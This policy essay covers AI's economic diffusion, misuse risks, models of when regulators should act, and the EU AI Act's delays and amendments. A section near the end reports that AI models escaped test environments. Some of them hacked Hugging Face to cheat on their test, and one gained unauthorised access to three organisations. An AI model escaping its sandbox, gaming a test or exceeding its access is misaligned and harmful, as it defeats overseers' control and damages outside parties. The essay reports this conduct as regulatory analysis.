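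The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. Developers who used all three made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to the code), and the number of lines of code grew about seventeenfold. But these developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (versions that users can install).

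Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. A simplified version with one step and equal weights is:

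Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of AI-written code, H is the human effort spent reviewing it and Y is the finished output. All three start at 1, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If A doubles while H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. If A grows without limit, Y approaches a 26% increase.

App stores show a similar pattern. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the effects could be larger.

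These findings support the claim that AI's effects are slow, but not that its adoption is slow. The developers adopted three generations of tools in about four years, and were held back afterwards by work that AI didn't yet do. Better models could take over some of that work.

AI companies have probably gone furthest in adopting AI. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports a securities filing in which Anthropic also said that its engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic is an unusual institution, because its staff built the tool and can test code before relying on it. If its experience resembles that of the GitHub developers, the extra code has produced a far smaller increase in finished work.

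Fast adoption at an AI company could still undermine the theory, because it may speed up invention. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan maintained that the theory is correct unless something like this happens, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

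### Forecasts that were too cautious

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated AI progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

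However, most forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts this combination of rapid invention and little economic change. But adoption also went faster than forecasters expected. Most had thought that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July 2026, while expert forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of that year.

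Calm economic statistics in 2026 also can't show how long the calm will last, since they would look much the same whether AI were going to transform the economy in five years or in forty. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. Averages can hide early harm as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the evidence on productivity across the economy as early and mixed, but reports signs that the effects on employment fall disproportionately on the youngest workers in exposed occupations.

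Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI partly because they expect few tasks in which it far outdoes trained people with good tools. In particular, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters on geopolitical events, and this prediction is now close to being tested. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but a little more progress by AI would refute it.

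### One capable user is enough

The economic evidence concerns changes that many people or firms have to make. A single skilled criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's network without redesigning a factory, retraining a workforce or satisfying a regulator, so slow adoption by institutions doesn't delay the harm. How soon it becomes possible depends on how quickly capable models are invented, plus the few months that open-weight models take to catch up. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that AI agents solved 93% of the problems in a cybersecurity test, up from 15% in 2024.

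Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They write this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), responding to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. Their argument about employment depends on slow diffusion, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares. A reader can therefore consistently accept one argument and reject the other.

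Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to gain at least as much as attackers. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found far more flaws than any human could. Anyone can download them, but they came to be used mainly for defence because a company has deeper access to its own software than an outsider does. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were rough. When computer worms were new, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Software makers eventually responded with safer browsers and operating systems, faster updates and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers.

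Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the obstacles to an attack lie mostly outside the model. Someone planning a fraud by email might ask AI to summarise an employee's public posts and then write a persuasive message. Each request looks innocent, so the model often cannot distinguish a criminal's request from a marketer's. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor support tracking dangerous materials and screening DNA orders.

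This is good advice about where to put defences, but their own theory implies that institutions will be slow to adopt them. An attacker can adopt a new tool alone in an afternoon, while a hospital has to approve it, train staff, and update old equipment without interrupting care. Even if defenders use AI to find a flaw first, thousands of organisations may remain exposed until they install the fix. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 can already turn published Firefox fixes into attacks on browsers that haven't been updated. Slow adoption gives regulators time to deal with job losses, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit known flaws.

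Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies face real risk, and want governments to pay for stronger defences for them. They also describe the US government as bad at this work, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They see some value in testing models before release if it gives defenders time to prepare, but expect tighter restrictions to gain only a few months. Their disagreement with Thompson is therefore largely about whether the government would be worse at strengthening thousands of organisations or at controlling a few companies.

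The argument from outside obstacles is stronger for biology than for hacking, which needs no laboratory. But some of those obstacles are rules that governments haven't finished writing, such as requirements to screen private buyers' DNA orders. Resilience also includes recovery, which is easier for a company restoring files from a backup than for a country after an epidemic.

### Which harms leave time to learn

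In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that workforce policy respond to observed effects, such as workers losing their jobs. They recommend that security measures instead respond to what AI can do, and to whether that changes the balance between attackers and defenders or weakens existing safeguards. In a survey they cite, AI researchers' median estimates were that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and that all labour would be automated by 2116. These dates deserve little weight, because AI researchers badly underestimated progress in mathematics, but the 69-year gap shows that they expect adoption to lag far behind capability.

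Employment fits the phased model fairly well. Most firms have to reorganise before AI can replace many of their workers, official statistics will record much of the change, and retraining or income support can still help people after it has begun. The model fits less well where customers can switch to AI without reorganising anything, as when a client stops hiring a freelance translator. Copywriters and translators had already lost substantial work by early 2025.

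Decisions about medical treatment or credit also leave time to learn, provided someone checks the results. A hospital can compare a tool's predictions with what happened to its patients, and a regulator can order the hospital to stop using the tool. Acting late does not help patients the tool has already failed, but it protects later ones. Many of the rules in these fields existed before AI, so regulators can enforce those and need to write fewer new ones.

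The phased model fits harms to chatbot users, such as emotional dependence, less well. These harms may become a large social problem only once chatbots have millions of users, but chatbots already have that many, and no institution has to change first. Evidence of the harms may also arrive slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars, where a crash is fairly easy to trace to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm it causes and regulators have been slow to act.

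Cyberattacks fit the phased model badly, because a capable model can cause serious damage before most organisations have adopted AI for anything important. Regulators can still learn from early attacks and require better defences, so late rules have some value, especially if the first attacks are small. Biological misuse fits worst, because it might produce no small early cases to learn from, and the first clear evidence of harm could be an outbreak. Regulators therefore have to act before anyone is harmed, relying on tests of what the models and design tools can do.

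## How much time does a regulator have?

Rules for a few companies can contain a dangerous capability only until an open-weight model has it too. A rough estimate of the time a regulator has is therefore:

time available = open-weight lag − response time

The response time covers noticing the problem, deciding on a measure and bringing it into force. Recent estimates of the lag by Epoch AI and AISI range from four to seven months, so five months serves as an illustration:

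| Response time | Example | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | An emergency order to one company | Almost 5 months |
| 2 months | The DEA's listing of three compounds related to 7-OH | 3 months |
| 39 months | The EU's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | −34 months |

The two longer examples begin with a formal notice or proposal, so they leave out the time officials took to notice the problem.

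The slowest stage of regulation varies by technology. Congress took decades to take up car safety but then passed a law within a year. Officials noticed the problem with synthetic DNA early and have spent most of the time since deciding what to do and putting it into effect, so better monitoring would have saved little time.

The exact lag matters most to a regulator whose response takes about as long as the lag. A regulator that needs five months to respond will be a month late if the lag is four months and two months early if it is seven. The difference hardly matters for a 39-month process, which would finish more than two years late either way.

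A regulator with time to act may still be unable to control a technology's spread. A British or American rule that takes effect in the second month can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its model's weights in the fifth, though governments can use the time to fix vulnerable software.

### Adoption during a three-year process

For harms that grow with the number of users, the S-curve of adoption is a better guide than the open-weight lag. Its simplest formula is the logistic curve:

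F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

F(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, m is the time when half of them have adopted, and k sets how steep the curve is. Grübler finds the same S shape outside industry, in the spread of Cistercian monasteries. The order began in 1098 and eventually had about 740 monasteries, nearly half of them founded between 1125 and 1155.

On a logistic curve, the odds of adoption (the number of adopters divided by the number of non-adopters) grow exponentially at rate k. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, so they grow 81-fold in between. Since the natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.39/k.

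Suppose a legislature starts a three-year process when adoption reaches 10%. If the rise to 90% takes 40 years, k is about 0.11 a year and the odds grow by a factor of 1.39 in three years, so adoption is about 13% when the rule arrives. If the rise takes ten months, the odds grow 81-fold every ten months, so adoption reaches 90% after ten months, 99.9% after twenty, and practically 100% by the time the rule arrives.

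To regulate the faster technology by the time it reaches 13% adoption, the legislature would have to finish in about 23 days. If it still took three years, it would have to start when one person in 48 million had adopted the technology, which is about seven people in the United States.

Ten months is an assumption, and chatbot use has grown more slowly than that. If everyone in the world is a possible user, a logistic curve fitted to the twelvefold growth in OpenAI's weekly users between 2023 and September 2026 takes about five years to rise from 10% to 90%. A three-year regulatory process that began at 10% adoption would end at roughly 60%. Ten months is more plausible for a biological design tool with a small professional audience, or for a new feature in a product that people already use.

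### The case for waiting

Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Value of Waiting* (2025) that the best response to a widening gap between technology and law is often to wait. The argument borrows from finance the idea of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A firm with this option can wait to find out whether the investment is a good one. Likewise, a regulator who holds back a rule can write it later with better information, so the benefits of acting now have to outweigh the loss of that flexibility.

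Waiting need not leave AI unregulated. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already apply to it. *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* (2025), Rinehart's longer version of the argument, cites the Justice Department's case against Meta over biased housing advertisements and the Federal Trade Commission's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, both of which applied existing law to algorithms. Such powers strengthen the case for waiting, because a regulator that already has the ones it needs can skip most of the deciding stage.

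Rinehart's answer on existential risk, that "detection is more important than prevention", is weaker. Detection shortens only the time regulators take to notice a problem, and they can't recall a model whose weights are already public.

Environmental economists developed a similar idea in the 1970s and used it to argue for caution about development. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a landowner who could clear a forest for farming. The landowner can still clear it next year but can't restore it once it is gone, so the option to wait counts against clearing it now. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights is in much the same position. The OECD adds that delay gains nothing if the information needed to decide will never arrive.

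Both kinds of irreversibility can be present at once. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models a government that can cut pollution now or wait ten years to learn how harmful it is. Money spent on cutting pollution can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but some of the pollution persists, which favours acting now. In one example, the policy costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it immediately. Waiting is nevertheless better by $87 million, because the government avoids the expense if the harm proves small. If the pollutant disperses at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now is better by $162 million.

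### When waiting costs more than acting

The same trade-off for a dangerous technology needs only four quantities:

- p is the chance that the technology is seriously dangerous.
- C is the cost of controlling it.
- H is the harm it does if it is dangerous and nobody controls it.
- s is the share of that harm that is already irreversible when a late rule arrives.

Acting early costs C whether or not the danger is real. A regulator who waits pays nothing if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, the regulator can accept the whole harm, H, or impose control late, which costs C and leaves sH of the harm in place. The regulator picks the cheaper of the two, so:

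expected cost of waiting = p × min(H, C + sH)

Take p = 0.1, C = 5 and H = 100. These values are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| Share already irreversible (s) | Cost of acting early | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.13 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 |

Waiting is better than acting early only when s is below 0.45. If harm becomes irreversible at the same rate as adoption, the 40-year technology has an s of 0.13 when the three-year process ends, and waiting costs 3.2 less than acting early. The ten-month technology has an s of practically 1, and waiting costs 5 more. A rule is useless by then, so accepting the harm costs less than adding the cost of control to it.

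The regulator's speed matters as much as the technology's. Adoption goes from 10% to 45% in about four and a half months on the ten-month curve, and in about 18 years on the 40-year curve. A regulator who can finish within that period can still wait for evidence. If the regulator took two months to respond, even the ten-month technology would have reached only 21% adoption when the rule arrived, and the loss from waiting would be 2.6.

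However, adoption can be a misleading measure of irreversible harm. For cars, s was lower than adoption because old cars wear out. But s could be close to 1 for an open-weight model that is good at hacking, even when hardly anyone has downloaded it. In that case, the open-weight lag sets the regulator's deadline.

### Rules that miss, and evidence that comes only from use

The calculation assumes that an early rule prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, acting early leads to a loss of 5 from the control plus an expected 5 from the remaining harm, for a total of 10, the same as doing nothing. With these numbers, an early rule has to prevent more than half of the harm to be worth having.

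Rules for AI could easily fall short of that. Rinehart quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball on a Texas bill that would have made companies update their risk documents whenever they substantially modified a model. Ball pointed out that developers of frontier language models make such changes almost monthly, so they would be rewriting the documents constantly. Late rules also fail, as Britain's ban on mephedrone largely did.

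Waiting is useful only if regulators learn something in the meantime, and economists disagree about how that learning happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes, no matter how few people use it. Some uses may be impossible to reverse. For example, they suggest that schools could come to depend on chatbots and be unable to give them up even if students learn less. In their model, it is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

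Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly, provided the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's capabilities. A short delay then loses little compared with the long-run gains, while a disaster would do much more damage. Rinehart also relies on the value of waiting but gives nearly the opposite advice, that the regulator should wait rather than the users.

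*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms are discovered only through use. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 2 per period if it is harmful, and has a 60% chance of being harmful. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful, so society can then stop or continue. If people value the second period at 90% of the first, the chance to continue safely is worth 0.36, which is more than the 0.2 lost.

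That result depends on being able to stop. If adoption is irreversible, the same numbers give an expected loss of 0.38, because society suffers the damage in both periods. Gans finds that a limited trial can still be worthwhile in some irreversible cases.

The right assumption depends on the harm. Nobody could have learned from a laboratory test how millions of people would behave with AI companions, but testing institutes can measure a model's hacking skill on simulated networks before anyone uses it to attack a hospital. How fast evidence arrives also matters. In climate policy, according to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a fast-approaching tipping point favour early action.

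Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period, and raise or lower the cap as evidence comes in. A developer who privately learns of a danger can go slower than the cap, and one who is too optimistic can't go faster. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the developer knows or wants. But the regulator has to be able to enforce the cap, and nobody can limit how many copies of a published model people run.

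### A disputed probability

People who agree on everything else in the calculation may still disagree about p. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters on AI's extreme risks in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100. With C at 5 and H at 100, someone who puts p at 0.3% would never impose controls in advance, while someone who puts it at 30% would do so even for the 40-year technology, because waiting would cost 5.4.

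Experience may not show whether a technology is safe. If the feared harm is rare and extreme, every month without a disaster makes a developer more confident, even when the technology is dangerous. *Robust Technology Regulation* shows that this slowly growing confidence is the worst case for a regulator who has set no firm limit, because the developer keeps going until the harm occurs.

Greater uncertainty can also favour waiting. When Pindyck widened the range of possible harm but kept the average the same, the advantage of waiting grew from $87 million to $506 million. The harm could now turn out to be zero, in which case the government would have spent the $2 billion for nothing.

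### Measures that a regulator can undo

Early action is much cheaper if the regulator can reverse it. Suppose 90% of the cost of control is recovered if the technology proves safe. Acting early then costs 5 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it isn't, or 0.95 on average. Waiting is better only when s is below 0.045, so acting early is better even for the 40-year technology. Similarly, in Pindyck's model, acting now beats waiting by $98 million if the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost.

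Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose such a measure in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator decides whether a system can go straight to the public or must begin with a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. This suits closed models because the developer can withdraw them.

In practice, 90% is optimistic. A company that loses its lead over a rival during a trial doesn't get it back when the trial ends. Temporary measures can also become permanent, as the American ban on fentanyl-related drugs did.

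Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, suggest spending early on the government's ability to act while holding off on heavy rules. They want reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, staff who can test models, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. They accept much of the case for waiting, but point out that a capable agency takes years to build, so a government that waits for clear evidence before starting may be too late. A government that had prepared this way could respond to dangers it hadn't predicted. With a five-month lag, cutting the response time from six months to two would make a rule arrive three months early instead of a month late.

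## What happened to rules written years ahead?

The EU's AI Act is the fullest example of a law begun before most people had used the technology it regulates. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then amended and adopted it. Its duties begin in stages, so by December 2026 some had applied for almost two years while others had not started.

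| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on a text that covers general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply |
| July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus amends the Act |
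| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models |

### From uses to models

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses and classed others as high-risk, such as predicting whether someone will reoffend. The maker of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, use data of adequate quality and check the system against the law before selling it. The Commission presumed that systems outside the listed categories were low-risk.

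ChatGPT didn't fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem, rank job applicants or help a hacker. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the proposal had no definition of general-purpose AI and addressed only systems designed for specific purposes. Legislators had to add such models while they were negotiating the rest of the proposal. AI companies lobbied against including them, and negotiators were still arguing about it in the weeks before the deal of December 2023.

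The final Act gives developers of general-purpose models duties that apply however customers use the models. All developers must document their models, and those with the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing used in training, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control.

These duties began 32 months after ChatGPT's launch. For another year the Commission had no power to enforce them, so developers could refuse a request without risking a fine. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its AI Office spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the office also planned to act on warnings from a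 panel of independent scientists.

### Waiting for technical standards

The high-risk duties had a different problem. The Act describes them in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, without giving a figure. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that a system that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what would satisfy a regulator.

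Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the European Commission's request. A committee drafts the text, national members and other interested parties comment on it, and the members then formally vote on it. A finished standard has no legal effect until the Commission has checked that it matches the Act and published a reference to it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

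The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and asked for delivery by April 2025. That month the two bodies said they were behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, the same month that companies would have to comply. A timeline from the Council of the EU projected delivery in the second half of 2026, which would have left companies little or no time to apply the standards.

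adamleonsmith, in *What happened*, a newsletter article, attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the bodies writing them and an already tight timetable. The committee was also one of the largest and most diverse in the history of European standards, and it had to reach a consensus. Some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work, so the committee couldn't simply adopt a text from elsewhere.

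In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on any standard that got through the comment stage. They would deal with remaining comments in the next version, which the committee would start immediately after publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. One of the main standards, on how a company manages quality, came into force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the Commission's request and ten weeks after the high-risk duties had been due to begin.

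### What the Digital Omnibus changed

By then legislators had postponed those duties. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give two reasons. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies that member states had to set up, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, lists the old and new dates:

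| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI output by systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
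| Enforcement of duties for general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. That was quick for an EU law, but the legislators were mostly agreeing to a delay. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission had wanted the length of the delay to depend on when the standards were ready. Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the duties will apply even if the remaining standards aren't ready.

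For some systems the delay will last much longer than 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from another law firm, explains that a stand-alone high-risk system on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2027 and keep using it unchanged for years, since software doesn't wear out as cars do.

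The two new bans had a different history. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after sexually explicit fakes, and possibly images of child abuse, appeared there. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission acted because of X's AI tool Grok and used the Digital Services Act, an existing law on online platforms. The Commission's Omnibus proposal contained no ban on such tools. Parliament asked for one, and negotiators agreed to it on 7 May. It took effect on 2 December, about ten months after the investigation began.

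The bans restrict both sellers and users. A company may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards. Unlike the high-risk duties, the bans have no exemption for systems already on sale. Under the recitals, what a developer must do if people get around the safeguards depends partly on how it released the system, including whether it was open source. That may excuse a developer from correcting copies it cannot reach.

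The same amendment slowed the high-risk rules and added bans quickly because the high-risk rules need more preparation. A company that sells a hiring tool has to show that its data, accuracy and supervision are good enough, so somebody first has to set standards and appoint people to check them. Legislators could describe the banned images in a few paragraphs, and the harm was already familiar and widely condemned. There will certainly be disputes over which safeguards are adequate, but companies can understand the ban's purpose without a finished standard.

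Timing also helped the ban. Legislators had to pass the Omnibus before August or the high-risk duties would have begun without standards, so a ban attached to it could not easily stall. If Parliament had sought the ban as a separate law, that law would have needed its own Commission proposal and its own place in the legislative schedule.

The rule on marking AI output requires developers to put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video. A grace period gives only systems that were on sale before August more time to comply than the original Act allowed, but less than the Omnibus would have given them before the negotiations. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* describes the final text as cutting this period from six months to three, although 2 August to 2 December is four months.

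### A code of practice in ten months

The Act let developers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice until CEN and CENELEC published standards. Independent experts started drafting the code in September 2024 and published it in July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline but just before the duties began. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter explains how developers of the most capable models can assess and reduce systemic risks.

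The drafters finished in a quarter of the time the quality-management standard took. They consulted developers, researchers and campaigners, but they didn't need consensus among national standards bodies. They were writing for a handful of large companies instead of every business that sells a medical device or a hiring tool, and they could work from those companies' existing safety policies.

Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed all of it. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta signed nothing. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way. Christoph adds that under the Commission's guidelines they can expect more requests for information than signatories, and more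 detailed ones.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists, including policymakers, academics and campaigners, over two rounds in mid-2024. Of those who answered the question, 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, assessments and codes of practice. One of them cited Britain, where developers had promised testers early access to models and, according to this respondent, did not provide it. The survey took place before the code existed. The code differs from a bare promise because the Commission can now fine a developer that neglects the duties behind it.

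### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, less than two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

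From 2 August the Commission could demand documents, evaluate models directly, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Christoph gives the maximum fines as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of the most capable models got extra questions about systemic risk.

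The requests about the escapes followed in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Even a December opening would come almost five months after OpenAI's disclosure, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

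The Act may not cover the escapes. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are released on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, adds that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. On this reading, a developer has no duty to assess a model's risks or report a serious incident until it releases the model. Some lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover testing.

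People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this view some support because at least one duty starts before release. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. It may also matter whether a company was already selling a model when it ran the test, since it would then be harder to argue that the model was exempt as unreleased. Stan identifies one of the escaped OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship.

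Whichever side is right, the wording reflects an assumption that danger begins when customers get access. But an AI agent with tools can attack an outside company while the agent's developer is still deciding whether to release it. Huxiu contrasts the wording with an Illinois law that explicitly lists development among its triggers.

### The wrong target, or an early start?

One reading of this history is that early laws regulate the wrong things. The Commission wrote the Act around specific uses, but the most important AI products of the following years had no specific use. Legislators then added rules for models on the market, but the first serious incidents to test those rules involved models still in internal testing. More than five and a half years after the proposal, the high-risk duties, which the Commission planned first, still do not apply.

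That criticism of the original target is too harsh. Employers, banks and police forces still use AI to make decisions about people, and those decisions can still be unfair. The 2021 list was incomplete, but most of it remains relevant. Institutions also change slowly in these areas, and a regulator can often correct mistakes, so a delay does less harm there than it would for hacking. But the delay is more harmful than it looks, because systems already on sale are exempt and more of them will be in use by the time the rules apply.

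The other reading is that an early framework let the EU add rules and powers quickly. If the Commission had instead proposed a law on the day ChatGPT launched, and it had moved at the Act's actual pace, duties for general-purpose models would have begun in March 2027 and enforcement in March 2028, each 19 months later than the actual dates. This comparison favours waiting because it allows no time for drafting the proposal. But a short law about models alone might have passed faster than one that also dealt with policing, schools and toys.

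The bans on sexual images are better evidence for the second reading, because legislators could add them to an existing list of prohibited practices and use penalties already in the Act. Similarly, the AI Office could send formal questions about the escapes within three months because Parliament and Council had agreed on its powers years earlier. Without the Act, the EU would have had to either request voluntary answers or start a new law after the incident.

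The survey by Ojanen and colleagues contains support for both readings. In it, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Only 34% expected the Act's risk-based approach to be future-proof as general-purpose systems improved, 24% thought this unlikely, and the rest were neutral. One respondent said that the Act had taken years to draft, yet many people still considered it rushed and premature. Another feared that waiting for wide adoption would let the market settle into an unsafe state that is harder to change. A third was hopeful because the Act provides ways to amend it, but noted that past updates had been slow.

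The experts agreed most about enforcement. When asked what would keep the Act flexible, 84% rated sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities as important, compared with 61% for a definition of AI that doesn't depend on a particular technology. Only 29 of the 203 people invited took part, almost none of them from industry, so these percentages reflect the views of a small group of specialists. They also answered before anyone had enforced the Act's rules on models.

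Events since then mostly support them. The standards bodies and national authorities delayed the high-risk rules, although the legal text had been ready since 2024. The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule because the code was ready and one central office could enforce them.

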